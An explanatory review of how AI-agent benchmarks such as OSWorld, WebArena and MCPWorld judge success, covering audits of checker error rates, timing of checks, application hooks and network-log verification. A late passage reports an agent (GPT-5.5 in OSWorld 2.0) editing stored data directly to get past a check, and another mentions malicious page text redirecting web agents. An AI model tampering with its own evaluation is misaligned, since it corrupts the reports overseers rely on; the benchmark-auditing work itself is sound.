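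Without these checks, a broken test could give a wrong verdict in either direction. If the location never changed, an agent that relied on its first reading would pass without facing the problem. If the confirmation page didn't show the new location as promised, the agent would fail for missing information it hadn't received. An earlier version of the code tested for success first, so it never applied these checks to successful runs. When Kadu and colleagues reviewed 53 successes from that period, they found that nine broke at least one version of the rule about what must have reached the model.

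Researchers could discard inconvenient failures by calling them invalid runs. Kadu and colleagues fixed the rules for exclusion in advance and allowed at most two replacements for each version of a task. They counted a run as a failure if it used up its actions without succeeding. If the change never fired, they replaced the run in the clinic experiment but counted it as a failure in the insurance experiment. Replacing such runs could make an agent that often gets lost before it reaches the form look better than it is, but the researchers excluded only two of the 53 clinic attempts for any reason.

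### Testing the checks on corrupted records

A checker that verifies the order of events can also be wrong. Kadu and colleagues tested theirs by corrupting saved records of real runs, for example by moving the change of location ahead of the step where the agent read the old one. A good checker should reject the corrupted records and accept intact ones.

For one test, GPT-6 designed 56 cases from the written rules and a description of the records, without seeing the code. Kadu and colleagues turned the designs into records themselves and ran only 36 of the cases, 26 corrupted and ten intact. EnvOS caught 24 of the corrupted records and reached no verdict on the other two, while simple checks of the raw logs accepted 19 of the 26 as clean.

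Another test was more independent, because a Gemini agent designed the cases and wrote the program that produced them. EnvOS caught 25 of 39 corrupted records, while simple log checks caught 4. But EnvOS accepted 12 of the corrupted records as clean and wrongly rejected 3 of 16 intact ones. Kadu and colleagues dispute the expected verdict in 19 cases, though they report the results with the original labels. The contrast with the first test suggests that a checker does much better on errors its designers helped construct.

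In a further test, the program that rechecks validity missed a timing error. It accepted an altered record in which the agent confirmed its booking before the location changed, even though a run in that order couldn't have tested what it was supposed to test. Kadu and colleagues also found 11 defects while developing EnvOS, seven of which had already affected the code behind at least one recorded verdict.

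The evidence about agents covers only two office tasks in one simulated workplace, with a single run for each booking or claim in each version. The agents used a browser interface that gave them text as well as screenshots, so the results may not carry over to agents that control a whole desktop. Kadu and colleagues planned a version of the insurance task with screenshots alone, but cancelled it before running any model on it because some pages didn't fit on the screen and some values were illegible.

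### When the result has to be right

These cases involve different ideas of success. Let *C*ₜ be the set of states that would satisfy the user at time *t*. It carries a time because the right answer can change. A benchmark could then use any of three criteria:

- Correct at the end: *s*_T is in *C*_T, where *T* is the time of the final check.
- Correct at some point: *s*ₜ is in *C*ₜ for at least one moment during the run.
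- Correct at the irreversible act: *s*ₐ is in *C*ₐ, where *a* is the moment when the agent sends, pays, books or approves something.

They can give different verdicts on the same run:

| Run | At the end | At some point | At the irreversible act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pauses a program at the right line, then lets it finish | Fail | Pass | No such act |
| The agent publishes a product, then hides it by mistake | Fail | Pass | No such act |
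| The agent approves £600 under a limit that later rises to £700 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The agent emails a salary list to the wrong person, then to the right one | Pass, if the check looks only for the right email | Pass | Fail |

The final state is the best criterion for documents, settings and records that the user will keep using. It lets the agent make and correct mistakes, as people do. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses it even for tasks where new messages arrive partway through, so an agent that acts too early can still pass if it notices the new message and repairs its work.

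Passing a run if the state was correct at any point suits tasks where the event is the goal, such as pausing a program or playing a particular scene of a film. For most other tasks, this criterion is too lenient. Any run that is correct at the end was also correct at some point, so replacing an end-state check with this one can only add passes. An agent asked to set a certain default printer could try all ten printers in turn, leave the wrong one selected and still pass.

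Payments, sent messages, approvals and many bookings need the third criterion, because a later correction may not undo the harm. The checker needs a record of when the agent acted and what the right answer was at that moment. The designers also have to decide which acts count as irreversible. A message to a large group usually does, for example, but a hotel booking with free cancellation is easy to undo.

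A correct act isn't always enough, since an agent could make the right booking and two wrong ones. EnvOS also requires a single commitment, no unrelated changes and a final report that agrees with the record. For a payment, a sensible check would confirm that the agent paid the right amount to the right person only once, and that the accounts were in order at the end.

### Longer waits and repeated checks

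Waiting before the check helps when the result will arrive without further action, as with a video export or a delayed synchronisation. It doesn't resume a paused program, republish a hidden product or move a cursor that started on the wrong line. If the right answer can change, waiting makes the check less reliable. For example, if the answer changes at random about once an hour, a check made ten minutes after the agent's decision has a 15% chance of comparing that decision with an answer that has since changed.

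Repeated checks during the run, known as polling, can show that a task was complete before something undid it. Polling can also help when the correct answer changes during the run, but only if the checker records that answer each time as well as the agent's work. It doesn't correct a faulty start, because every check would use the same mistaken expectation.

Polling can also disturb the run. A checker that presses Ctrl+S every few seconds would interfere with the agent's typing and might save changes that the agent would have discarded. Reading the interface is less intrusive but can be slow, because a full accessibility tree in OSWorld can be very large.

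If a single passing result is enough for a run to pass, checking more often also raises the chance of a false positive. If each check has a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing an unsuccessful run, and errors are independent, 100 checks would wrongly pass 39% of unsuccessful runs. Errors in repeated checks are rarely independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a rule that is reliable enough to apply once may still pass too many unsuccessful runs when applied every second.

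## How often the verdicts are wrong

Researchers measure a checker's error rate by judging the same runs again more carefully, usually by having people review the screenshots and actions. Several groups have done this since 2025. The error rates they found range from zero to 44%, partly because they reviewed different runs and partly because they divided by different totals.

### Reviews of failed runs

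Dong and colleagues took 150 recorded failures from public collections, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web benchmarks. For each run, reviewers decided whether the agent had really failed, the checker had rejected correct work, the task was broken, or there was too little evidence to tell.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
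|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0–14% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% | 10–22% |

False negatives make up 10.7% of the 150 verdicts (interval 6.7% to 16.6%) and broken tasks 4.7% (2.3% to 9.3%). Dong and colleagues give the interval for the total, and the other intervals were calculated from the counts using the same method (Wilson's). The intervals for single benchmarks are too wide to show which one is worst. The 15.3% total depends on how many runs the researchers took from each benchmark, so it isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general.

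The causes of wrong verdicts are clearer than their rates. WebArena's checker rejected acceptable answers, including one from an agent that correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts in a books forum. On AssistantBench, agents ran into a broken search engine and tests meant to block bots.

Gan and colleagues reviewed every run that GPT-5.5 failed on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, in four settings. The agent kept structured notes in all four, and in two it also received written guidance about the usual procedure. Reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the evidence showed that the agent had done what the task required. They accepted different formatting, harmless extra text, a different order where order didn't matter, and completed changes that the checker had missed, but not half-completed forms or answers with no support on the page.

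| Setting | Recorded successes | Successes after review | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 5.45 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 7.27 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 8.49 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 7.27 |

The review also changed the comparisons between settings. In the recorded scores, the agent without guidance completed six fewer tasks with 25 steps than with 15. After review, the difference was one task. Guidance appeared to make no difference at 15 steps, but the corrected scores include three more successes with guidance. These results are weak evidence about guidance or step limits, because each setting had one run per task and the effect of guidance was not statistically significant. But the checker's errors were about as large as the effects such an experiment is meant to measure.

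### How far the reviewers agreed

A review depends on the reviewers' judgment, and reviewers often disagree. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model label all 150 runs separately, and the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause on 74 of them. Two groups of people then labelled 104 runs, made up of those 74 and 30 on which the models agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The labels for the other 46 runs come from the models alone.

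On the 104 shared runs, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% wrong. These runs were harder than average, so the figures don't estimate the error rate for the whole sample. All four reviewed the same evidence, but the highest figure is more than twice the lowest.

The two human groups gave the same label to 85.6% of the runs. That sounds high, but most of the runs were real failures, so two careless reviewers who nearly always chose "real failure" would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

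κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The human groups reached a κ of 0.59 with each other, which implies that chance would have produced about 65% agreement. Between a human group and a model, κ was 0.19 to 0.32. The models agreed with each other more, with a κ of 0.71 across all 150 runs, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

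Dong and colleagues also repeated the models' review without screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 detected 8 false negatives, down from 14, and Claude detected 6, down from 10. An audit that relies on text logs would probably miss many of the checker's mistakes.

### Reviews that included the passes

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed reliable verdicts on OSWorld-Verified to test VAGEN, a judge model described in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. The benchmark's scripts passed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 55.9% of 361 tasks, or about 202. Reviewers checked all of the passing runs and found no false positives.

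Two researchers then reviewed the roughly 159 runs that the script had marked as failures. One found 37 false negatives and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Where they disagreed, Cui and colleagues kept the script's verdict, so 34 is a cautious count. Counting those 34 runs as successes raises the agent's success rate from 55.9% to about 65.4%. In some of the rejected runs, the agent had used a method that the script didn't account for, such as changing Chrome's language with shell commands.

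*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these reviews. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on web tasks, regardless of whether the official checker had passed each run. A second expert labelled one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first label on whether the run had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

On the 1,106 runs in the test set, 83.8% of the checkers' passes were right, but the checkers passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. Lù and colleagues publish percentages, from which these counts follow:

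| Benchmark | Runs | Successful, according to experts | Successful but failed by the checker | Unsuccessful but passed by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 55 | 17 |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 33 | 8 |
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena++ (longer office tasks) | 348 | 52 | 32 | 4 |
| All | 1,106 | 295 | 130 | 32 |

In one WebArena task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed because the checker accepted only the name.

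The WebArena figures probably don't hold for the full benchmark, because Lù and colleagues sampled up to eight tasks for each combination of website and type of check, which gives rare types more weight than they have in WebArena. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may follow instructions about answer format more closely.

### The same errors with different denominators

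The number of false negatives can be divided by the recorded failures, by all runs or by the runs that really succeeded. The results look very different:

| Audit | False negatives | Share of recorded failures | Share of all runs | Share of true successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 16 | 10.7% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gan and colleagues, 25 steps with guidance | 12 | 10.5% | 7.3% | 19.0% |
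| Cui and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 | 21.4% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Lù and colleagues | 130 | 14.3% | 11.8% | 44.1% |

The OSWorld scripts that Cui and colleagues examined look the worst in the table when their errors are measured against recorded failures, but the best when measured against true successes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about two-thirds of the tasks, so there were few real failures to outnumber the false ones. The agents in the study by Lù and colleagues succeeded on only about a quarter, and their many real failures make the checkers' mistakes look rare by the first measure.

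Suppose a checker wrongly fails 15% of successful runs and never passes an unsuccessful one. Its errors would appear as follows for three agents:

| True success rate | Wrong verdicts as a share of all runs | Wrong verdicts as a share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 57.4% |

The checker is equally reliable in all three rows. A figure such as Dong and colleagues' 10.7% can help someone decide whether to believe a particular failing verdict on a similar agent. It can't be added to or subtracted from a published score, and it doesn't apply to agents that succeed much more often.

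### From error rates to scores

The share of true successes is the rate needed to work out the effect on a score. It goes into the earlier formula for the published success rate, written here with *s* for true success, β for the false-negative rate and α for the false-positive rate:

observed score = *s*(1 − β) + (1 − *s*)α

In their best setting, Gan and colleagues had 51 recorded successes and 63 after review. They didn't review the passes, so we assume for now that all 51 were right and α = 0. The true success rate is then 63/165 = 38.2%, and the observed rate is 51/165 = 30.9%. The formula becomes 0.309 = 0.382 × (1 − β), so β = 12/63, or 19.0%. In the other three settings, β is between 15.5% and 24.6%.

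The corrected score assumes that all 51 passes were right. If 12 of them were wrong, they would cancel the 12 recovered successes and the original score would be right by accident. This is plausible, since 21% of the passes were wrong in the WebArena runs that Lù and colleagues reviewed. The same share of 51 would be about 11 runs, which would leave 52 true successes and a score of 31.5%. GPT-5.5 may well produce fewer false passes than the older agents did, but a review of failures alone can't establish this. The corrected 38.2% is best read as the highest score that the evidence supports.

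#### Equal agents with different scores

β isn't the same for every agent, because a checker tends to recognise the methods that its designers had in mind. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct results from the expected method and 60% of correct results from any other. Two agents both complete 60% of the tasks, but one of them likes to write scripts:

| Agent | Successes that used an unexpected method | β | Observed score |
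|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly uses menus | 10% | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| Often writes scripts | 50% | 22.5% | 46.5% |

A leaderboard would show them more than eight points apart. It would also rank the second agent below a weaker one that had the first agent's habits and a true success rate of 52%, because that weaker agent would score 47.6%.

In the runs that Lù and colleagues collected, experts judged that GPT-4o succeeded on 31.3% of all its tasks and Qwen2.5-VL on 22.3%. The official checkers scored them at 16.3% and 19.5%, which put GPT-4o three points behind instead of nine points ahead. An error rate averaged over both agents would have hidden this reversal, whether it came from the agents' methods or just the wording of their answers.

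#### The highest possible score

If an agent completes every task, *s* = 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − β. That agent would score 81.0% with the β of 19.0% from Gan and colleagues' best setting, and 85.6% on OSWorld-Verified with Cui and colleagues' 14.4%.

The best agent on the August 2026 leaderboard scored 90.2%, so the second of these limits doesn't apply to it. If none of its passes were wrong, its β was at most 9.8%. The benchmark's maintainers may have repaired some checks in the meantime, newer agents may use expected methods more often, or some of the passes may be false. β describes one agent on one version of a benchmark, so it needs to be measured again when either changes.

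How strictly a faulty check limits an agent's score depends on the type of fault. If the reference answer is wrong, no correct solution can pass, but if the check recognises only one of several good methods, an agent can still pass by using that one. Developers who tune an agent on the benchmark could therefore raise its score just by getting it to use the methods the checks recognise.

### Faulty tasks

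Some audits examine the tasks instead of the runs. For Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, one author inspected all 361 tasks and another reviewed a random sample. The published percentages reflect the rate at which the two agreed. About 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36, had errors serious enough to make them invalid. A similar share depends on live internet data, but the two groups may overlap, so together they may make up less than 20% of the benchmark.

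Some of the instructions are also faulty, including several that don't ask the agent to do anything and one that refers to a film list the reviewers couldn't identify. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects no more than 28% of tasks, because people completed 72% of them in the original study. That limit is doubtful, since a person can guess what an ambiguous instruction is meant to say and pass.

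*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of all 812 WebArena tasks. The team clarified instructions and repaired checks that didn't match the instructions. It replaced substring matching, which looks for the expected words anywhere in the answer, with comparisons that account for the type of value. For tasks that change something, it added checks of the website's stored data.

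Agents also have to answer in a fixed format, with separate fields for the type of operation, the outcome and any requested data, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* documentation. This is meant to reduce false negatives from text the checker can't interpret, and also false positives, because the checker verifies both the operation and its outcome. False negatives fell by about 11% for the one baseline agent the team evaluated. Because this figure is a reduction, it can't be compared with the error rates above, and it doesn't show how many false negatives remain.

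*Surfer 2* (2025) reports that the agent's developers reviewed WebArena and corrected 71 of its 812 tasks (8.7%). The errors ranged from typos to contradictions that changed the result. Miyai and colleagues estimated about 20% for WebArena, but they included ambiguous instructions. Corrections from an agent's own developers also need some caution, because developers have more reason to look for mistakes in tasks their agent failed.

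Repaired tasks can still become unusable. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the repaired WebArena tasks because the researchers couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia that those tasks need.

The share of wrong verdicts depends on the agent being tested as well as on the share of faulty tasks. Suppose 36 tasks have reference answers that reject all correct work. A perfect agent and an agent that can't do any of these tasks both fail all 36, but the verdicts are wrong only for the perfect agent. If a check instead accepts too much, it may raise the weak agent's score but doesn't change the perfect agent's.

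### Lax checks and false positives

This also explains most of an apparent conflict over OSWorld. Epoch AI found checks that accept too much, such as one that passes any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom. Cui and colleagues reviewed all the passes and found none that were wrong. Both findings can be right, because a lax check gives a wrong verdict only when an agent produces a bad result that the check accepts. If an agent zooms out to a sensible level, the lax check passes it correctly.

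The agents that Cui and colleagues tested may not have made those mistakes. Even for Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero errors in about 202 passes is consistent with a true error rate of up to roughly 1.5%. A different agent could do worse, especially if its developers had trained it on the checker's verdicts, because that training rewards anything that passes.

False positives are easier to find on WebArena. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that problems with WebArena's string matching inflate agents' performance by 5.2%. Substring matching can pass an answer that says "not" before the right word, or one that lists every possibility. According to *Surfer 2*, 176 WebArena tasks require the answer to include certain text, and only 45 require an exact match.

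WebArena's checker makes errors in both directions, which is how Zhu and colleagues could find that it overstates performance while Gan and colleagues found that it understates performance. In the study by Lù and colleagues, 17 false passes on WebArena added 5.5 percentage points to the score and 55 false negatives removed 17.7, so the overstatement Zhu and colleagues measured was the smaller of the two effects.

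WorkArena's checks of ServiceNow records do well in both studies that cover them, though Dong and colleagues' result, no errors in 24 failures, makes them look slightly better than they are. Lù and colleagues found no false passes among 34 passes, but three false negatives among 30 failures. All three were runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experts judged 68.8% of that model's runs successful, while the checker passed 50.0%. Dong and colleagues drew their WorkArena runs from the same collection, so either their sample missed these three or their reviewers judged them differently.

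Checking stored records does not always prevent false positives. WorkArena and OSWorld showed none, but four of the 24 passes were wrong on WorkArena++, which has longer tasks on the same ServiceNow platform as WorkArena. A longer task has more requirements, and the designers can forget to check one of them.

Most of the evidence on false positives comes from Cui et al. and Lù et al., because Dong et al. and Gan et al. reviewed only failures. Reviewing only failures can raise an agent's score but never lower it. Checking passes is slow when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a checker's passes are wrong, reviewers would have to examine about 300 passes and find no mistakes.

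## Checking from inside the application

When a user confirms a new setting, a particular function in the application normally changes the stored value. A checker attached to the application can detect when that function runs. Yan and colleagues argue that such an internal event is the most reliable evidence of success, as long as it corresponds directly to the outcome the user wanted. Their benchmark, MCPWorld, waits for the event rather than for the agent's claim that it has finished. It can therefore detect a program pausing at a breakpoint, and it can read information that the application encrypts or never saves.

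### Three ways to attach a checker

The right technique depends on how the application works. For programs compiled from languages such as C++, Yan and colleagues use Frida, a tool that modifies a running program without changing its source code. Tools of this type usually overwrite the first instructions of a chosen function in memory with a jump to the checker's code. When the application next calls the function, the checker's code reads the arguments, reports them and lets the original function continue. For an online order, one hook could monitor the function that adds an item to the cart, as a sign of progress, and another the function that confirms the order.

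Applications written in Python, Java or JavaScript are easier to extend from within. The checker loads a small piece of code, called a probe, into the application to inspect its objects or subscribe to its events. For example, if a code editor emits an internal event when a file compiles, the probe can report that event to the checker.

The third technique is to query the application. Some programs have an interface for reading their state, and others keep structured logs or a database. MCPWorld's checker reads these to verify both intermediate steps and the final result. In practice this is hard to distinguish from output matching, and OSWorld already queries VLC in much the same way. In both cases, the checker has to query the application at the right time.

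### One task from source code to verdict

One MCPWorld task is to limit the upload speed of a given torrent (a shared download) in qBittorrent, a file-sharing program written in C++. Suppose the limit is 100 KB/s. Yan and colleagues describe their procedure in general terms, and for this task it would go roughly as follows:

1. The annotators search the source code, about 1.1 million lines, for the places that change a torrent's upload limit. Language models help with the search.
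2. They set a limit by hand while a debugger shows which functions run, in what order and with what data.
3. They choose the moment that settles whether the task is done. A click on OK is too early, because the program might still reject the value. The function that changes the limit, here called `setUploadLimit`, is a better choice.
4. They write the conditions for success: the function must receive the right torrent and the right number.
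5. Before the run, the benchmark restores qBittorrent's saved data, starts the program and attaches the hook.
6. The agent opens the torrent's options, types 100 and presses OK. `setUploadLimit` runs, the hook reports the torrent and the number, and the checker records a success.

The rule in the fourth step can still be wrong. qBittorrent's options window uses units of 1,024 bytes, so typing 100 sets a limit of 102,400 bytes per second. An agent that calls a function directly might reasonably send 100,000. A rule that accepts only 102,400 would fail that agent over a difference of about 2%, which few users would notice.

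The choice of moment is harder when a server is involved. MCPWorld includes Zulip, a chat program, and one task is to send a direct message. The annotators could attach a hook at several points:

| Event | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The click on Send | The agent pressed the button |
| The function that sends the request | The program tried to send the message |
| The function that handles the server's reply | The server accepted or rejected the message |

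All three are internal events, but only the last is good evidence that the message went out. Yan and colleagues recommend checking at this kind of moment, such as when a function updates the program's memory after an update arrives from the server.

### One checker for clicks and function calls

MCPWorld has 201 tasks in ten open-source applications: VS Code, Zotero, OBS Studio, Zulip, Joplin, FreeCAD, QGIS, Anki, qBittorrent and Blender. All ten have tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for software to offer functions to AI models. Yan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the screen, mouse and keyboard alone, with the MCP tools alone, and with both. Each attempt had a limit of 300 seconds.

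| What the agent could use | Task success | Key steps completed | Task success without shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface actions | 70.65% | 68.82% | 67.00% |
| MCP tools | 53.23% | 59.78% | 43.00% |
| Both | 75.12% | 69.63% | 65.50% |

The first column of results is the paper's main comparison, but the appendix shows that the agent could also run shell commands in all three conditions. Without shell commands, the agent with both MCP tools and interface actions did slightly worse than the one with interface actions alone. The advantage of combining the two therefore seems to depend on the shell. The low score with MCP tools is also due in large part to the tools themselves, since nearly half of the failures in that condition occurred because the application's tools lacked a function that the task needed.

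One checker could score all three conditions because the different routes lead to the same function inside the application. An agent that works through the screen reaches `setUploadLimit` through the options window, while one that calls a tool reaches it through qBittorrent's programming interface. The hook is on that function, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on recorded clicks. Such comparisons are increasingly needed, and *OSWorld-MCP*, a later benchmark, also assesses tool calls and interface actions together.

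A check of qBittorrent's saved settings would also treat these agents equally, provided that the program had written the settings to disk. It would even accept a route that a hook might miss, since a hook detects only routes that pass through the code it monitors. In one VS Code task, for example, the agent has to rename every file with a certain ending. It could do this with a single shell command, without using VS Code's rename function. A hook on that function would report nothing, although every file would have the right name.

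### Key steps that successful runs may have skipped

MCPWorld also records key steps, the intermediate milestones that annotators marked for most tasks. Average key-step completion was 1.8 percentage points lower than the success rate with interface actions and 5.5 points lower with both kinds of tool. This suggests that some runs reached the goal without steps that the annotators considered essential. If every successful run had completed all its key steps, the average would be at least as high as the success rate, because steps completed in failed runs can only add to it.

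The argument works only if both averages cover the same tasks and give them the same weight. Two of the 201 tasks have no key steps. Even if the agent completed them, leaving them out would reduce the success rate only from 70.65% to 70.35% with interface actions, and from 75.12% to 74.87% with both, so these two tasks don't explain the gap. Weighting might explain it, because tasks have between one and seven key steps, and if Yan and colleagues pooled all the steps, the longer and harder tasks would pull the average down. But they define the measure per run, which makes pooling less likely.

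The averages may also cover different attempts. The agent tried each task three times in each condition, but the headline success rates equal exactly 142, 107 and 151 of the 201 tasks. Averages over 603 attempts would rarely all equal whole numbers of tasks, so Yan and colleagues probably reduced each task's three attempts to one verdict. If they counted the best attempt, the headline scores are pass@3 rather than single-attempt success rates. If they also averaged key steps over all three attempts, the gap could appear without any skipped steps.

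Skipping could still plausibly explain at least part of the gap. Yan and colleagues say they deliberately let agents take shortcuts with shell commands, which can bypass key steps. They give this as the reason success and key-step completion differ when the agent has only MCP tools. But key-step completion was higher than success in that condition, so the explanation fits the other two conditions better.

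A missing key step could also mean that the agent did the step in a way the hook didn't detect. In another VS Code task, the agent has to open a file, replace a name and save the result. If opening the file in the editor is a key step, an agent that replaces the name with a shell command will miss it. A checker inside the application can therefore depend on the agent's route, as a recorded demonstration does, if its designers choose events that occur on only one route. MCPWorld limits the effect of this problem by reporting key steps separately from task success.

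### Events that the agent later reverses

A function call shows that something happened, but the result may not last. Suppose the agent sets the torrent's upload limit to 100 KB/s, then reopens the options to check its work and accidentally removes the limit. A checker that records success at the first correct call would still pass the run.

To fix this, the checker can keep listening and use the last value it records, but then it must catch every function that could change the limit. Or it can query the limit once more at the end, which is simpler and catches changes however they were made. For most settings and documents, a hook therefore works best combined with a check of the final state.

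Some MCPWorld tasks have the opposite problem. In one, the agent must create a deck of flashcards in Anki and then delete it. In others, it must add a card and undo the addition, or change FreeCAD's language and then change it back. An agent that did nothing could leave the same final state as one that did everything right, so a checker needs an ordered record of events to distinguish them. Few people would request these exact tasks, but they might well ask an agent to test a keyboard shortcut or make a trial recording, as in two of the OBS Studio tasks.

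A correct run also doesn't always trigger the expected event. In one Zulip task, the agent must check whether the user is subscribed to a channel and subscribe them if not. If the user is already subscribed, a correct agent changes nothing and no subscription event occurs. MCPWorld restores the same data before every run, so its annotators know which case applies. With different starting data, the same hook could mark a correct run as failed.

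### What hooks depend on

The annotators need to understand the code well enough to find the decisive function. MCPWorld's applications range from about 280,000 lines of code for Anki to 6.1 million for FreeCAD. Frida doesn't need the source code, but finding the right function in a large compiled program without the source can take a lot of reverse engineering. Yan and colleagues restricted the benchmark to open-source applications for this reason, and acknowledge that this limits the range of software. Such a benchmark can't easily include the commercial programs that many people use at work.

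Hooks also depend on the application's version. A developer can rename a function, split it in two or move the change elsewhere in the code without altering the screen. A compiler can also merge a small function into the code that calls it, which removes the separate call. The hook may then fail to attach, or attach but never run. In the second case, every agent appears to fail the task. Freezing the version prevents this but makes the test less realistic, as freezing a website does.

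As with page selectors, designers could find a hook that never fires by replaying a known correct run, and Yan and colleagues already have a recording of a person completing each task. Designers would also need incorrect runs to find a hook that accepts too much.

Injecting code into a program to monitor it can change how the program behaves. *Flexible Non-intrusive Dynamic Instrumentation for WebAssembly* (2024) gives the example of a program that reads its own code as data. Injection changes the data that program reads. An emulator, which imitates the processor in software, can observe the program without altering it. Most office software probably doesn't read its own code, but a hook on a function that runs thousands of times a second could slow an application down, and some of the tasks depend on timing.

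The biggest gap in the evidence is that Yan and colleagues report no error rate for their checker in the main text or appendix. They call it robust and accurate, but the scores in the table measure the agent. To measure the checker's error rate, people would have to review a sample of both passes and failures, as Cui and colleagues did for OSWorld's scripts. Until then, the argument for hooks rests on their design and on examples such as the breakpoint. Those examples show that hooks can catch events that other checks miss, but not that their verdicts are right more often overall.

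### Internal state instead of internal events

D'Oro and colleagues propose a broader principle, which they call privileged verification. A benchmark should check success against the environment's internal state as far as possible, rather than against screenshots or a judge model's assessment. They use "internal" more loosely than MCPWorld does. A database query after the run counts as privileged verification, even if no hook detected the change when it happened. Seven of the ten earlier benchmarks they assess fully satisfy the principle, including OSWorld, which Yan and colleagues classify as using external checks.

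This version is easier to apply, since designers don't have to find the function that made the change. It also accepts any route to the right state. But it misses events that leave no trace, such as the agent creating and then deleting the deck.

D'Oro and colleagues say that privileged access makes verification deterministic and tamper-proof. A deterministic check always gives the same verdict for the same state, but that verdict can be wrong if the rule is bad. "Tamper-proof" is too strong for a desktop on which the agent can run commands, because the agent may be able to edit the stored data directly, as GPT-5.5 did in OSWorld 2.0.

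Internal state can also be misleading when the starting state is wrong. VisualWebArena is one of the seven benchmarks that satisfy the principle, yet its checker gave agents credit for forum subscriptions left over from earlier runs. D'Oro and colleagues address this with a separate principle that an automatic test should confirm, before any run, that each starting configuration is feasible, that its data are consistent and that the task isn't already complete. None of the ten benchmarks fully meets this requirement, and only three meet it in part.

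### Checking the browser's requests

WebArena Verified, the repaired version of WebArena, checks the traffic between the browser and the website. During the run, the browser logs every request and the server's response. As ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains, the checker searches this log for a request with the right address, method (usually GET for loading a page or POST for submitting a form) and status code. It can also check the form's contents and the page the request came from.

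In the documentation's example, the agent has to open the page for product 123 in a shop. The log shows that the browser loaded the home page, a search page and then the product page. The run passes because the last address is correct, the server returned status 200 (success) and the browser came from the search page. The third condition depends on the route, so an agent that typed the product's address directly would fail. Designers can leave this condition out when the route doesn't matter.

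This approach avoids the selectors that break when a page changes, although it still depends on the site's addresses. It can also detect temporary actions, such as sorting a table, if they send a request. Researchers can score the saved log again later, so if they discover a faulty rule, they can correct the verdicts on old runs without paying for new ones. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* shows that each result includes a code identifying the exact version of the rules and tasks that produced it.

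ServiceNow acknowledges that the network log can't confirm how the page looks, whether it contains certain text, or what its scripts hold in the browser's memory. The log also doesn't show the stored record, so the checker infers a change from the request and the reply. The abstract of *WebArena Verified* describes verifying backend state for tasks that change something, but according to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* release notes, network logs now cover these checks.

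A checker that infers the outcome from network requests can be wrong if the agent later undoes its action. By default, ServiceNow's checker uses the most recent request that matches the expected address, according to its *NetworkEventEvaluator* page. If an agent saves the wrong price and then corrects it through the same form, the checker correctly uses the second request. But if the agent creates a forum post and then deletes it through a different address, the checker still uses the request that created the post, even though the post is gone.

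The method has more trouble with agents that don't use the recorded browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with Baya, an agent that writes a program before it sees the website. The program calls functions that the researchers prepared for each site, so that malicious text on a page can't redirect the agent. Some of these functions call the site's programming interface, and others operate a separate browser in the background. Neither kind produces the expected request in the browser that the benchmark records.

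Suppose three agents have to create a post on Postmill, the forum in WebArena:

| What the agent does | Is the post there at the end? | Verdict from the recorded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the form in the recorded browser | Yes | Pass |
| Creates the post through the programming interface | Yes | Fail |
| Submits the form, then deletes the post | No | Pass, unless another check covers the deletion |

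The second verdict has the same main weakness as action matching, because it penalizes the agent for reaching the right result by another route. Checking the request favors one route because the two routes haven't yet met at that point. A hook on the server function that saves the post, or a query to the forum's database, would check after they meet and so treat both the same. WebArena's sites are self-hosted, so designers could add either.

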